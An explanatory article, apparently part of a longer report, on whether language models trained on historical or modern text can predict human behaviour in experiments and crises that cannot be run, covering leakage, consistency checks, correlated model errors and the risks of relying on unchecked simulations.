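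The Zurich team of Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, with Guohui Jiang, has trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built Talkie-1930 from English text written before 1931. Other teams have built models of Polish before 1918, described in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), and of classical Chinese up to 1840. Economists have built families of models with a new cut-off every year from 1999 to 2024 to test financial forecasts without look-ahead bias.

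Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe how they built one such model, TypewriterLM. Almost 98% of its text comes from Harvard library books that software had already converted from page images to text. The researchers kept only books that had been converted accurately, dropped short fragments and rejoined words broken at the ends of lines. They also removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses that had entered the files since 1913. The rest of the text came from parliamentary debates, scientific papers, trial records and smaller collections.

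Some later text still got into the training data. The researchers selected books by the main date in the catalogue, which for a series can be the year of its first volume. An American series on mineral resources began in 1882, so its later volumes passed the filter, including one that described the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918. TypewriterLM could give the year of the founding. An earlier version could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789. Talkie's developers did not use modern AI systems to read the scanned pages, because such systems can insert present-day facts. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie still correctly identified the American president of 1936.

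Training a model to answer questions can also introduce modern influence, because developers usually take the example answers from a modern model. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from a passage written before 1913, plus common words such as "the". Talkie's developers took their examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then used a language model as a judge to improve Talkie's answers, according to their release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The programmer Simon Willison concludes that the chat version is not entirely free of modern influence. If the judge rated answers higher when they sounded decent to a modern reader, this step could distort predictions of cruelty in the same way as ordinary assistant training.

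Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. Each question described an event, and a modern model judged whether the answer added correct information. One of TypewriterLM's two chat versions added correct information for 20.3% of events before its cut-off and 0.6% of those after it. The second figure could understate leakage, because the model also failed on most events before the cut-off. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events were in its training text (0.6 / 20.3). The true share could be lower, because some of the correct details may have been guesses, or higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one or two volumes and be harder to recall. Luo and colleagues add that their test would not detect social values from after 1913, which could also have leaked in.

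### What the smaller corpus costs

Developers cannot commission more text from before 1913. The table compares time-locked models with Qwen3-4B, a modern model from Alibaba. A token is a word or part of a word. The last column gives scores on easy school science questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text | Science questions right |
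|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | – | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | – |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 77.4% |

Qwen3-4B has just over half as many parameters as TypewriterLM but was trained on more than 600 times as much text. On a benchmark about everyday activities, Qwen3-4B led TypewriterLM by 30 percentage points. The lead fell to 14 points when Luo and colleagues had the questions rewritten in older prose, so part of the gap comes from the language of the tests.

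This loss of ability makes failures hard to interpret. If TypewriterLM cannot predict how soldiers reacted to an order, text from before 1913 may contain too little information about such reactions, or the model may be too weak to use it. Talkie's developers have released a model that helps distinguish between these explanations. It has the same design as Talkie and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on modern text. If both models fail to predict the result of an experiment that the modern model's training text cannot have included, the age of Talkie's text is unlikely to be the main problem.

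*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent English-language life and thought between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to a given answer, but did much worse than commercial models when they had to write the answer themselves. For a question about conduct, comparing the probabilities that a model trained only on historical text assigns to "he obeyed" and "he refused" is therefore probably better than asking it for an essay.

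### Whether any of them has predicted human conduct

No published study appears to have compared a time-locked model's predictions with what people did in a later crisis or psychology experiment. Göttlich and colleagues say they will publish detailed results for Ranke-4B gradually. Other developers have mostly focused on scientific discovery. GPT-1905, for example, has a cut-off just before Einstein's 1905 papers, and Talkie's developers tested whether their model could learn to write computer programs from a few examples. These are tests of reasoning, and a model could pass them without being able to predict how frightened people behave.

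Luo and colleagues measured models' surprise at historical events, using the probability that each model gave to a short description of the event. Surprise was higher for events after the time-locked models' cut-offs, while a modern model showed no such rise. This is evidence that the cut-offs work, but it does not measure foresight. For that, researchers would need to compare real events with plausible ones that never happened. For example, a model trained only on text up to 1913 would pass if it gave a higher probability to the real declarations of war in August 1914 than to an invented peace conference that month. Researchers would also have to repeat the test for many crises, because a model that always gave war the higher probability would pass this one.

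Yakura and colleagues had 240 present-day participants talk to either Talkie or a modern model and guess how that model would judge various moral situations. Participants who had used Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. The researchers did not compare Talkie's judgements with those of people in 1930, and they warn that talking to such a model does not establish what a past population believed.

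A study published in 1934 could directly test whether Talkie has learned how people's actions at the time differed from what they said they would do. The sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants refused to serve them. When he later wrote to these businesses, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Talkie's training text ends before the study was published, so a researcher could ask it to predict both the refusals and the written replies.

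Researchers could also use a time-locked model to predict the results of Milgram's experiments, which should not appear in the training text of either Talkie or TypewriterLM. A predicted obedience rate of 1% or 2% would suggest that the older text reflects the same common opinion as the psychology students' forecasts. A prediction near 65% would be much better evidence that the model can predict behaviour than the same answer from a modern model. It would still be a single success, and people in 1961 may not have behaved like those who wrote Talkie's training text.

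Researchers could use wars to test a model's predictions of what ordinary people do, as well as what governments decide. Britain relied on volunteers until 1916, so researchers could ask a model with a 1913 cut-off what share of men in different regions and trades would enlist in the first months of a European war. They could then compare its many predictions with enlistment figures.

### Asking the dead

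Several of these projects follow a proposal by Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*. Psychologists cannot give questionnaires to people who died centuries ago, so they propose training a model on what a past society wrote and questioning the model instead. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, Varnum and colleagues call the simulated participants "faux individuals" and hope their answers can reflect the psychology of past societies.

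*What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a model trained only on older text represents the surviving archive, not past minds or populations. It says that claims about texts, public discussion and the population each need their own justification. For example, if a model trained on Victorian text condemns debt, that may be good evidence that Victorian books often condemned debt, and some evidence of how educated people discussed it. It is much weaker evidence of what a dock worker thought about debt, and weaker still of whether he borrowed money.

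Trial testimony from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, records the words of people who seldom wrote anything, but it makes up less than 0.1% of TypewriterLM's training text. Göttlich and colleagues report a related objection by the researcher Ahmad that archives also depend on which countries could preserve and digitise their documents and on which languages dominate. A model trained on these archives may therefore describe a colony mainly as its rulers saw it.

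Michael Varnum accepts that this is a challenge. In an interview with Scientific American, he suggested adjusting the models or weighting their answers, and comparing the results with other historical evidence. Weighting can help if every group left some writing. If labourers were 80% of a town but wrote 5% of its surviving texts, a researcher could weight those texts to count for 80% of the total. But a labourer who kept a diary in 1800 was probably unlike his neighbours, and weighting cannot represent people who left no writing. Comparison with other evidence is more promising. Parish registers, wage books and court records document what many people did even if they could not write, so researchers could check a model's predictions against them.

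### Questions a survey never asked

Modern surveys avoid part of this problem because they sample the whole population. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) wanted to fill gaps in the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' opinions since 1972. Most of its questions appear in only one or two years. For example, it began tracking one question on same-sex marriage only in 2006, so it doesn't directly show how many people would have agreed in 1985.

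Kim and Lee used 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 survey questions, reducing the answers to each question to two options such as "agree" and "disagree". A language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the wording of each question into a list of numbers. A second program learned a similar list for each respondent and each year from the answers. It then combined the three lists to estimate how likely a person was to agree with a given question in a given year. Kim and Lee estimated public opinion by averaging these probabilities, weighted so that the sample represented the population.

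To test the method, Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the data, trained the program on the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden answers. They repeated this until they had hidden all the data once. The ranking score in the table is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of agreeing to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, so random guessing would score 0.5.

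| What they hid | Ranking score | Correlation with actual shares | Shares predicted within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

The program filled gaps in a series well but poorly predicted answers to questions it had not been trained on. For about two-thirds of those questions, its estimate of public opinion was off by more than 10 points, even though the survey had asked related questions. Kim and Lee say that their results do not show how well the method would work on an entirely new topic, and they advise against using such predictions directly for high-stakes decisions.

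Other organisations' polls provided another check on the predictions for years when the General Social Survey had not asked a question. These predictions differed from matching polls by 12.0 points on average. When the survey had asked the question, its actual results differed from matching polls by 11.2 points, so the predictions were almost as close to the other polls as the real results were. But differences this large between real surveys make it hard to detect an error of a few points in the predictions. For same-sex marriage, the matching polls begin in 1992, so this comparison cannot check the estimates for the previous 20 years.

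Simple methods do at least as well when enough data exist. On the questions where Kim and Lee could fit a trend line to the question's own results, the best trend line had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for their language-model method. The language-model method does better when a question appears in only two years. It can also be used when a question appears in only one year, where no trend line can be fitted, and its average error in those cases was 5.1 points. Kim and Lee did not report the error from assuming that opinion had stayed the same in those cases.

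The method also depends heavily on real people's other answers. When Kim and Lee shuffled the lists of numbers that represented respondents, the ranking score for missing years fell from 0.857 to 0.720, whereas shuffling the years lowered it only to 0.849. For a forbidden experiment, researchers could at least question living people about other matters, which would make the prediction comparable to the last row of the table, but they have no such answers from the population of 1850. All of these tests concern what people tell an interviewer, so even an accurate reconstruction would not show whether people acted as they said.

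### Records of disasters that did not happen

Historical records can be as unrepresentative of what people did as of what they thought. Browning's evidence about Józefów comes largely from interrogations in the 1960s, when former policemen had legal reasons to play down what they had done. Most of the victims left no account. Records are also lost by chance. A German air raid in 1940 burned more than half of the British army's First World War service records, so historians know more about how many men volunteered than about who they were.

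Decisions that prevented a disaster are especially likely to be missing from historical records. A war produces casualty lists, inquiries, trials and memoirs, but an officer's decision not to act may leave only a line in a logbook, and his superiors may have reasons to keep it secret. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. The public learned of this only in the 1990s. If a model were trained only on text published up to 1990, its training data would include many accounts of how wars began but nothing about Petrov.

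This imbalance affects the test as well as the training. Suppose a local commander wrongly believed an attack had started in each of 100 border incidents. Ten commanders opened fire and 90 waited. Records survive of all ten shootings but of only 18 of the other incidents. In the surviving records, 10 of 28 commanders (36%) opened fire, although the true rate is 10%. A model that correctly predicted 10% would seem to be 26 points too low, and one that had learned to exaggerate aggression could get a perfect score.

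If researchers knew that one in five peaceful incidents had left a record, they could correct the rate by counting each of the 18 recorded ones five times. Usually they can only guess that share. If it were one in ten, the 18 records would represent 180 incidents and the true rate would be about 5%, whereas if it were one in two, they would represent 36 incidents and the rate would be about 22%.

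It is safer to start from records that an organisation kept regardless of the outcome, such as a duty log of every alarm, and then find out how each case ended. Hospitals, police forces, air traffic controllers and armed forces keep such logs, but many military logs of nuclear alerts remain secret.

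## Checks that need no human outcome

When there is no record of how people behave in the target condition, a researcher can still check a model's answers about that condition by comparing them with one another or with what the question means. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) explains that if two answers cannot both be right, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing one, because consistent answers can all be wrong.

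### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people would obey at severity level 8 and that 80% of those would go on to obey at level 9. Together, these answers imply that 48% would obey at level 9. If the model answers 30% when the researcher asks about level 9 directly, at least one of the three answers is wrong. The steady and threshold models would both pass this check, since each gives one consistent set of percentages.

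Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how closely a forecaster's contradictions correlate with its errors. They put groups of logically related questions to forecasters built on eight language models. The questions concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training cut-offs, so the researchers could also score the forecasts for accuracy. On checks like the one above, forecasters with larger contradictions also made larger errors, with a correlation of 0.92 for questions from prediction markets and 0.71 for questions based on news articles. A simpler check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, gave correlations of 0.60 for the market questions and −0.36 for the news questions, where forecasters that failed the check more badly tended to be slightly more accurate.

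Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because stronger models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, the answers became more consistent on the checks they had used, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks. Contradictions are a good reason to distrust a prediction, but researchers gain little by editing the answers until they agree.

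### Changing a few words

A model can also be consistent because it ignores what a question means. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* tests for this with 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. The researchers changed the meaning of each scenario by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each.

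| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, altered wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 (small version) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

A researcher who validated these models on the original wording would have found almost nothing wrong. On the altered wording, people's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4 rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81.

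The evidence against Llama and Centaur is less clear. Their ratings changed more than half as much as people's. Their original and altered ratings correlated at 0.80 and 0.83, compared with 0.54 for people, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In a second analysis, however, the change of wording affected both models' ratings differently from people's. Centaur did about as well as untuned Llama, so tuning on psychology experiments seems to have made no difference here. All four models are old, and newer ones may handle such changes better.

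Changing "shaving a man" to "shaming a man" clearly changes the meaning of a prompt, so a researcher can test whether a model responds to the change without collecting human ratings. The researcher can use the same kind of test on a forbidden obedience experiment by describing the victim's injuries as real in one prompt and as stage make-up in another. If the predicted obedience rate stays the same, the model is not responding to the feature that makes the experiment forbidden. The researcher should also try wordings that mean the same thing, which should not change the rate. A model that passes both tests may still be badly wrong about how much the obedience rate differs between real and fake injuries.

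### Changing one feature and moving others

When a researcher alters one stated feature of a situation, a model's prediction can change for the wrong reason, because the model also alters features that the prompt never mentioned. Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated this with 40 grocery products in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They set each product's price at 11 levels, from zero to twice the regular price, and gave a small version of GPT-4o one price per prompt. They then had the model fill in blanks about the shopper's situation. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days before the product expired.

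These links are plausible in ordinary sales records, since an expensive shop tends to charge more for everything. But in an experiment the researcher sets the price, and what a shopper paid last month cannot depend on it. Suppose a pack of cola and its rival both normally cost $6, and the researcher raises the cola to $9. If the model's implicit price for the rival rises to $8.50, simulated shoppers face a gap of 50 cents instead of $3, and too many of them keep buying the cola.

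Gui and Toubia also asked the model and 991 people whether they would buy each product. People were less likely to answer yes as the price rose. The model's rate of yes answers first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. The expiry dates may be one reason, since a simulated shopper might turn down very cheap milk that is about to go off.

Stating more of the background in the prompt can improve predictions, but it can also distort them. Adding demographic descriptions improved the results without fixing them. When the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave a competing product's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often give such comparisons little attention. In another data set, adding personal characteristics to the prompt reduced the model's error at first, but the error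 grew again as the list lengthened from 14 characteristics towards 30. Gui and Toubia attribute this to the model giving too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

Their own remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. They argue that "the price is $9" can stand for two questions: what shoppers do when a shop happens to charge $9, and what they would do if a researcher set the price at $9. The correct answers differ, so no model, however advanced, can get both right from the same prompt. They therefore add that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the average error of every model they tested by between 1% and more than 60%.

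The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, so the random prices may not explain all of the gain. The errors also remained large. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the share of people buying fell from 53 percentage points to 40. The original prompt did worse than always answering 50%, which can't be off by more than 50 points. Tuning on people's answers about other types of product helped far more, reducing the error to 13 points with the original prompt and to 11 when the researchers used the new prompt for both tuning and testing.

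An obedience simulation can have the same problem. Stories about permanent injuries are more often set in wars or prisons than in laboratories, so raising the severity of the injury might also change the setting that the model fills in. A researcher can check this with blanks like Gui and Toubia's, asking at each severity level what year it is, how old the participant is and whether the participant volunteered. These facts are fixed before the order is given, so they should not change with the severity. Beliefs formed after the order may change, because a real participant told to cause a permanent injury might well conclude that the experimenter is dangerous. A good simulation should include that reaction.

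Stating in the prompt that severity was assigned at random may reduce the confounding, but it also makes the description sound more like Milgram's experiments. The model may then repeat material about them from its training data. A researcher could compare predictions with and without the statement, although a large difference would not show which prediction is more accurate.

### Ten models that agree

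Models from several companies can agree on a prediction and still be wrong, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

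Shared training text is a likely cause, though Kim and colleagues did not measure it. If newspapers exaggerate how often crowds panic, every model trained on those newspapers can learn the same exaggeration. Similar post-training could have the same effect.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of shared mistakes, because a poor human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction. It is still useful for a rough calculation. Suppose ten models predict obedience at level 9, and each has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors were independent, the average of the ten predictions would typically be off by 10 / √10, or 3.2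 points. With a correlation of 0.65 between every pair, it would be off by

10 × √((1 + 9 × 0.65) / 10) ≈ 8.3 points

The ten models provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind could not bring the error below 8.1 points.

The spread of the models' answers would also understate the error in their average. The answers would have a standard deviation of only about 5.9 points, because the error the models share shifts all the answers together. A researcher who assumed the errors were independent would divide 5.9 by √10 and report a standard error of 1.9 points, less than a quarter of the true figure.

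A majority vote has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Identifying the best model required the correct answers, which nobody has for a target condition.

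Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If one model predicts that 20% of people would obey and another predicts 70%, at least one of them is wrong by 25 percentage points or more.

### Confidence and stated reasons

A model that gives the same answer every time can seem confident and still be wrong, as in the test on economics field experiments. In the rewording study, one original scenario described a person who took a shortcut in a marathon to win. In the altered version, the person simply ran the course to win. People gave the altered version an average rating of 1.22, but GPT-4 rated it −3.90, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 over ten runs.

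A researcher can also ask the model for a probability or a range. Most of the models in Vivalt's study gave ranges that contained the results of new economic experiments about as often as they should. But for more than half of the events in Paleka and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini gave probabilities for the event and its opposite that were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%.

Some researchers ask simulated participants to explain their choices. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of trust games in which researchers checked whether the models' explanations included beliefs, desires and intentions that fitted their decisions. They also cite experiments in which models' step-by-step explanations left out parts of the prompt that had systematically affected the answer. A model might write that a participant stopped because of the victim's screams when its answer actually depended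 on the participant's name.

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the prompt. If the model attributes refusal to the screams, they can remove the screams and see whether predicted obedience rises. They can then change the name, which the explanation did not mention, and see whether the prediction stays the same. In a stricter test, Binz and colleagues turned a strategy that a language model had described into a separate mathematical model and checked how well it predicted people's choices. The second test needs human data, so researchers can only use the first for a forbidden experiment.

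### Why believable answers prove little

Hullman and colleagues list several studies in which human judges rated how believable simulated behaviour was or tried to tell a model's text from a person's. Judges can catch obvious errors, such as a participant in 1961 who checks a mobile phone. But they compare a text with their own expectations, which can be badly wrong. The psychology students who predicted that at most 3% of people would obey Milgram would probably have found a simulation with 65% obedience unrealistic.

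Judges who see one transcript at a time also cannot check how common each kind of behaviour is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 simulated people obey in one simulation and 100 of 1,000 obey in another. Every transcript in both could be believable, although the predicted obedience rates differ by 80 percentage points.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* cites a similar finding from interviews, where podcast creators invented by ChatGPT seemed credible but had fewer clear-cut opinions than the real creators. It also cites research in which people rated GPT-4's moral judgements as more trustworthy and intelligent than human ones, but still recognised which were the model's. People can therefore prefer a text without thinking a human wrote it. High ratings may also result from assistant training.

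### Brain recordings

Binz and colleagues looked for evidence inside Centaur using brain scans, which track changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity. The people scanned had played a game called the two-step task. In the spaceship version, a player chooses a ship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and then chooses an alien who may hand over treasure. The chances of treasure change gradually, so players have to keep learning.

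Binz and colleagues used the numbers that Centaur calculates internally as it processes a record of the game to predict players' brain activity. They fitted a separate regression for each player and brain region, typically on two-thirds of the data, and tested it on the rest. Centaur's internal numbers predicted brain activity better than those of the untuned Llama. They took this as evidence that tuning on human choices had brought the model's internal workings closer to the brain's.

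A simpler explanation is that Centaur's internal numbers contain good predictions of the player's choice. *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the study, reports that the predictions of brain activity were most accurate in the left motor cortex. That region controls the right hand, which players used to press the buttons, and the preprint suggests that the result may reflect Centaur's success at predicting choices. Centaur also did better than Llama in the accumbens, a region involved in learning from rewards, and hand movements alone don't explain that result as easily. But activity in a region that responds to rewards will also be easier to predict from any program that tracks rewards well.

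*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the link between Centaur and the brain is indirect, because connecting them takes a separate statistical model for each person and brain region. It argues that the result shows only that Centaur's internal numbers contain slightly more useful information than Llama's. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) used a different procedure on the same recordings. They gave general-purpose models a description of the game's reward scheme, without tuning them or looking inside them, and still obtained high correlations with activity in brain regions. This shows that a high correlation with brain activity is possible without any special resemblance inside the model, but it does not refute Centaur's reported advantage over Llama, because it did not repeat the original analysis.

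Da Pelo and colleagues also gave Centaur two scores from 0 to 1 on the two-step task. It got 0.96 for how well it matched human performance and 0.17 for how far its design met the requirements of theories of human reward learning. The low design score depends partly on which requirements they chose. One was that the model's weights change during the task, which almost every language model in use would fail, even one that adapts well to feedback in its prompt.

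### Which information a model uses

A more direct check is to remove information from the prompt and see how the predictions change. Earlier researchers found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the participant's past choices. They suspected that the model was continuing patterns in those choices, such as a tendency to press the same button again, without using information about the task.

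Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more thoroughly on smaller models they had tuned on the same data as Centaur. Across about 30 experiments, they kept the prompt's layout and the participant's choices but replaced the details of what the participant had seen and the feedback that followed. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from tuning and pushed them below chance. The order of trials mattered only in the task where earlier responses determined what came next. The models were therefore using the content of the tasks, at least in the kinds of experiment they had been tuned on. On 18 experiments outside the tuning set, only three of the 14 tuned models beat the best untuned one.

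Giving a model a participant's real past choices can hide how it behaves when it has to continue from its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted the next choice well from a participant's real record. But when it continued from its own choices in a game where the better option suddenly became the worse one, some runs never switched. A researcher can spot that failure without new human data, because most people eventually stop choosing an option that has become worse. In a simulated obedience experiment, the model also continues from its own earlier answers, so a researcher should look for similar failures, such as simulated participants who never react to anything the victim does.

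### Predicting for the reasons people act

Even a model that uses the right information may process it in a way no person would. Anthis and colleagues call this "alienness" and mention small language models trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers who examined one found that it used trigonometry to reach the right answers. Da Pelo and colleagues compare such cases to aeroplanes and birds, which fly by different means. On this view, matching people's answers is no evidence that a model reaches them as people do.

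For someone who only wants a correct percentage, the mechanism matters little in conditions close to those where researchers have tested the model. Further away, they need a reason to expect its predictions to keep matching human behaviour, and a shared mechanism is the best one available, as in Steel's comparison of rats and people. If obedience depends on trust in the experimenter, and a model's prediction of obedience depends on something that works like trust, both should fall when an order makes the experimenter less believable.

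To show this, researchers would first have to establish that trust affects obedience in people, for instance by telling some participants that a doctor has approved the shocks. They would then look for a pattern of activity inside the model that rises and falls with the trust described in the prompt. Because a model can represent trust without using it to predict obedience, they would also have to strengthen or weaken the pattern directly and check that predicted obedience changed by about as much as it does in people when their trust changes. Finally, they would repeat the test with a description of the forbidden experiment to check that the model still relied on the same pattern, a step that needs no human outcome. None of the work on Centaur described here comes close to this standard, and Anthis and colleagues note that such mechanisms are difficult to identify in realistic settings with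 current methods.

A less demanding approach is to use the model to find a theory and then test it on people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices could generalize to human participants. In the task, people compared options with several numerical features. It closely resembled a task in Centaur's training data, and it avoided two known sources of problems because it gave no feedback and its trials were independent. The researchers recommend using human participants for tasks further from the training data.

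For obedience, a model might generate the hypothesis that people stop when they no longer believe the experimenter will take the blame. Researchers could test this hypothesis at the permitted levels of severity, which would give it human evidence of its own. It could still fail at the forbidden level if people there act for another reason. For example, the sight of a real injury might make them run from the room before they think about blame.

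## Relying on predictions that cannot be checked

A prediction about a forbidden experiment can pass every available check and still be wrong. Relying on it is risky if researchers most want simulated participants where they have no human data, nobody can see the simulation's errors there, and people trust it because it succeeded in other settings. The predictions with the least evidence behind them could then have the most influence, because there are no human results to compare them with.

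### Demand, hidden errors and trust

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) examines scientists' proposals for using AI. One, which Messeri and Crockett call "AI as Surrogate", is to generate artificial data where real data are too difficult, slow or expensive to collect. According to Jessica Hullman, the cases that attract supporters of simulation include ethically fraught situations and hard-to-reach populations.

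Much of the demand for simulated participants, though, comes from a wish to save money. An essay in Nautilus mentions a study in which simulated participants for exploratory research cost $2,125. The researchers estimated that human participants would have cost $375,000. Researchers who only want to save money can still check the model on a small human sample.

Errors in a target condition go unseen almost by definition, although some come to light later. An evacuation forecast may prove wrong when a wildfire eventually happens, but a prediction about a forbidden experiment cannot be checked this way. The Nautilus essay gives the example of a digital clock, which always shows the same time as an analogue one but does not tick. Checking the time more often would not reveal this difference.

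The evidence that success elsewhere produces too much trust is less direct. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when they had a heavy workload or a difficult task. In another experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. Messeri and Crockett call such mistakes illusions of understanding, and describe three that AI could encourage in science:

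- Researchers who can predict something may think they can explain it. A model might predict obedience rates well and leave its users believing that they know why people obey.
- Researchers may mistake the questions a model can answer for all the questions worth asking. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common and measures of actual behaviour less so. Simulation could push research further in that direction.
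- Researchers may think that a model has no point of view or can represent everyone's, when it reflects its developers and its training text.

Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, add that simulation may lead researchers to believe their findings apply more widely than they do. This problem is older than language models. Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't forget the world outside the lab*, describe researchers who overestimate how far their results hold outside the laboratory. But simulation makes it easier to produce results for settings that nobody has studied. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* argues that AI systems repeatedly seem human-like in lenient tests and then fail stricter ones, so trust based on early tests may be premature.

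A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls Crockett and Messeri's critique "correct but incomplete" because models can also make it easier to study more diverse groups. This is a good answer for most of psychology, but for forbidden experiments it helps only indirectly, by making the permitted versions easier to run.

None of this work measured whether a model's success on ordinary studies makes people trust its predictions about forbidden ones. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of readers the same forecast and telling only one group that the model had passed an ordinary test. Some increase in trust would be reasonable, but in the earlier example a pass justified raising a belief only from 50% to 53%. Readers who moved to 80% would be trusting the model far too much.

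### Simulated results in the next model's training text

According to taz, Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich, fears what he calls a degenerative process. He expects results from synthetic data to go into the next generation of synthetic data, which then produces further results. Messeri and Crockett likewise warn that errors may become harder to trace when developers train new models on the output of old ones.

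Suppose five models predict that 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of people would obey in a forbidden experiment. Researchers publish the average, 40%, and many articles repeat it. Each model's successor is trained on these articles, and its prediction is a weighted average of the published figure (80%) and the prediction it would otherwise have made (20%). The new predictions are 36%, 38%, 40%, 42% and 44%. The range has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 8 without any new data about people. A researcher who did not know where the 40% came from would see five models in close agreement.

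The weight of 80% is invented, and a few articles would have little influence on a subject that people have studied for decades. For a condition with no human data, however, simulated results could soon make up most of the available figures, and no new experiment would correct them. Researchers can label their results as simulated, but someone else can easily drop the label and write that "40% of people would obey".

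### The case for using the model anyway

Officials facing an emergency cannot wait for evidence that may never exist. If they don't use a model, they have to rely on another forecast, which usually hasn't been tested in that situation either. A flawed model could easily be more accurate than human forecasts as poor as the students' guesses about Milgram's experiment or the social scientists' predictions of social change.

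Officials can also combine a model's forecast with forecasts made by people. As Bickley notes, the combination worked better than either alone for the ordinary survey experiments in the *Nature* study, so it is a sensible starting point where nothing better exists.

These arguments answer the objection that a model's errors are invisible, since an expert's would be too, but there is still a danger in many people relying on the same model. Suppose 50 towns each have a planner with a 10% chance of badly misjudging an evacuation. If the planners' mistakes are independent, about five towns will get it wrong, and their neighbours can lend them buses. If all 50 towns use one model with a 10% chance of the same mistake, there is a 90% chance that none gets it wrong and a 10% chance that all do. The expected number of failures is the same, but if every town fails, none can help the others. Messeri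 and Crockett similarly compare science that relies on one kind of method to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

### What an error costs

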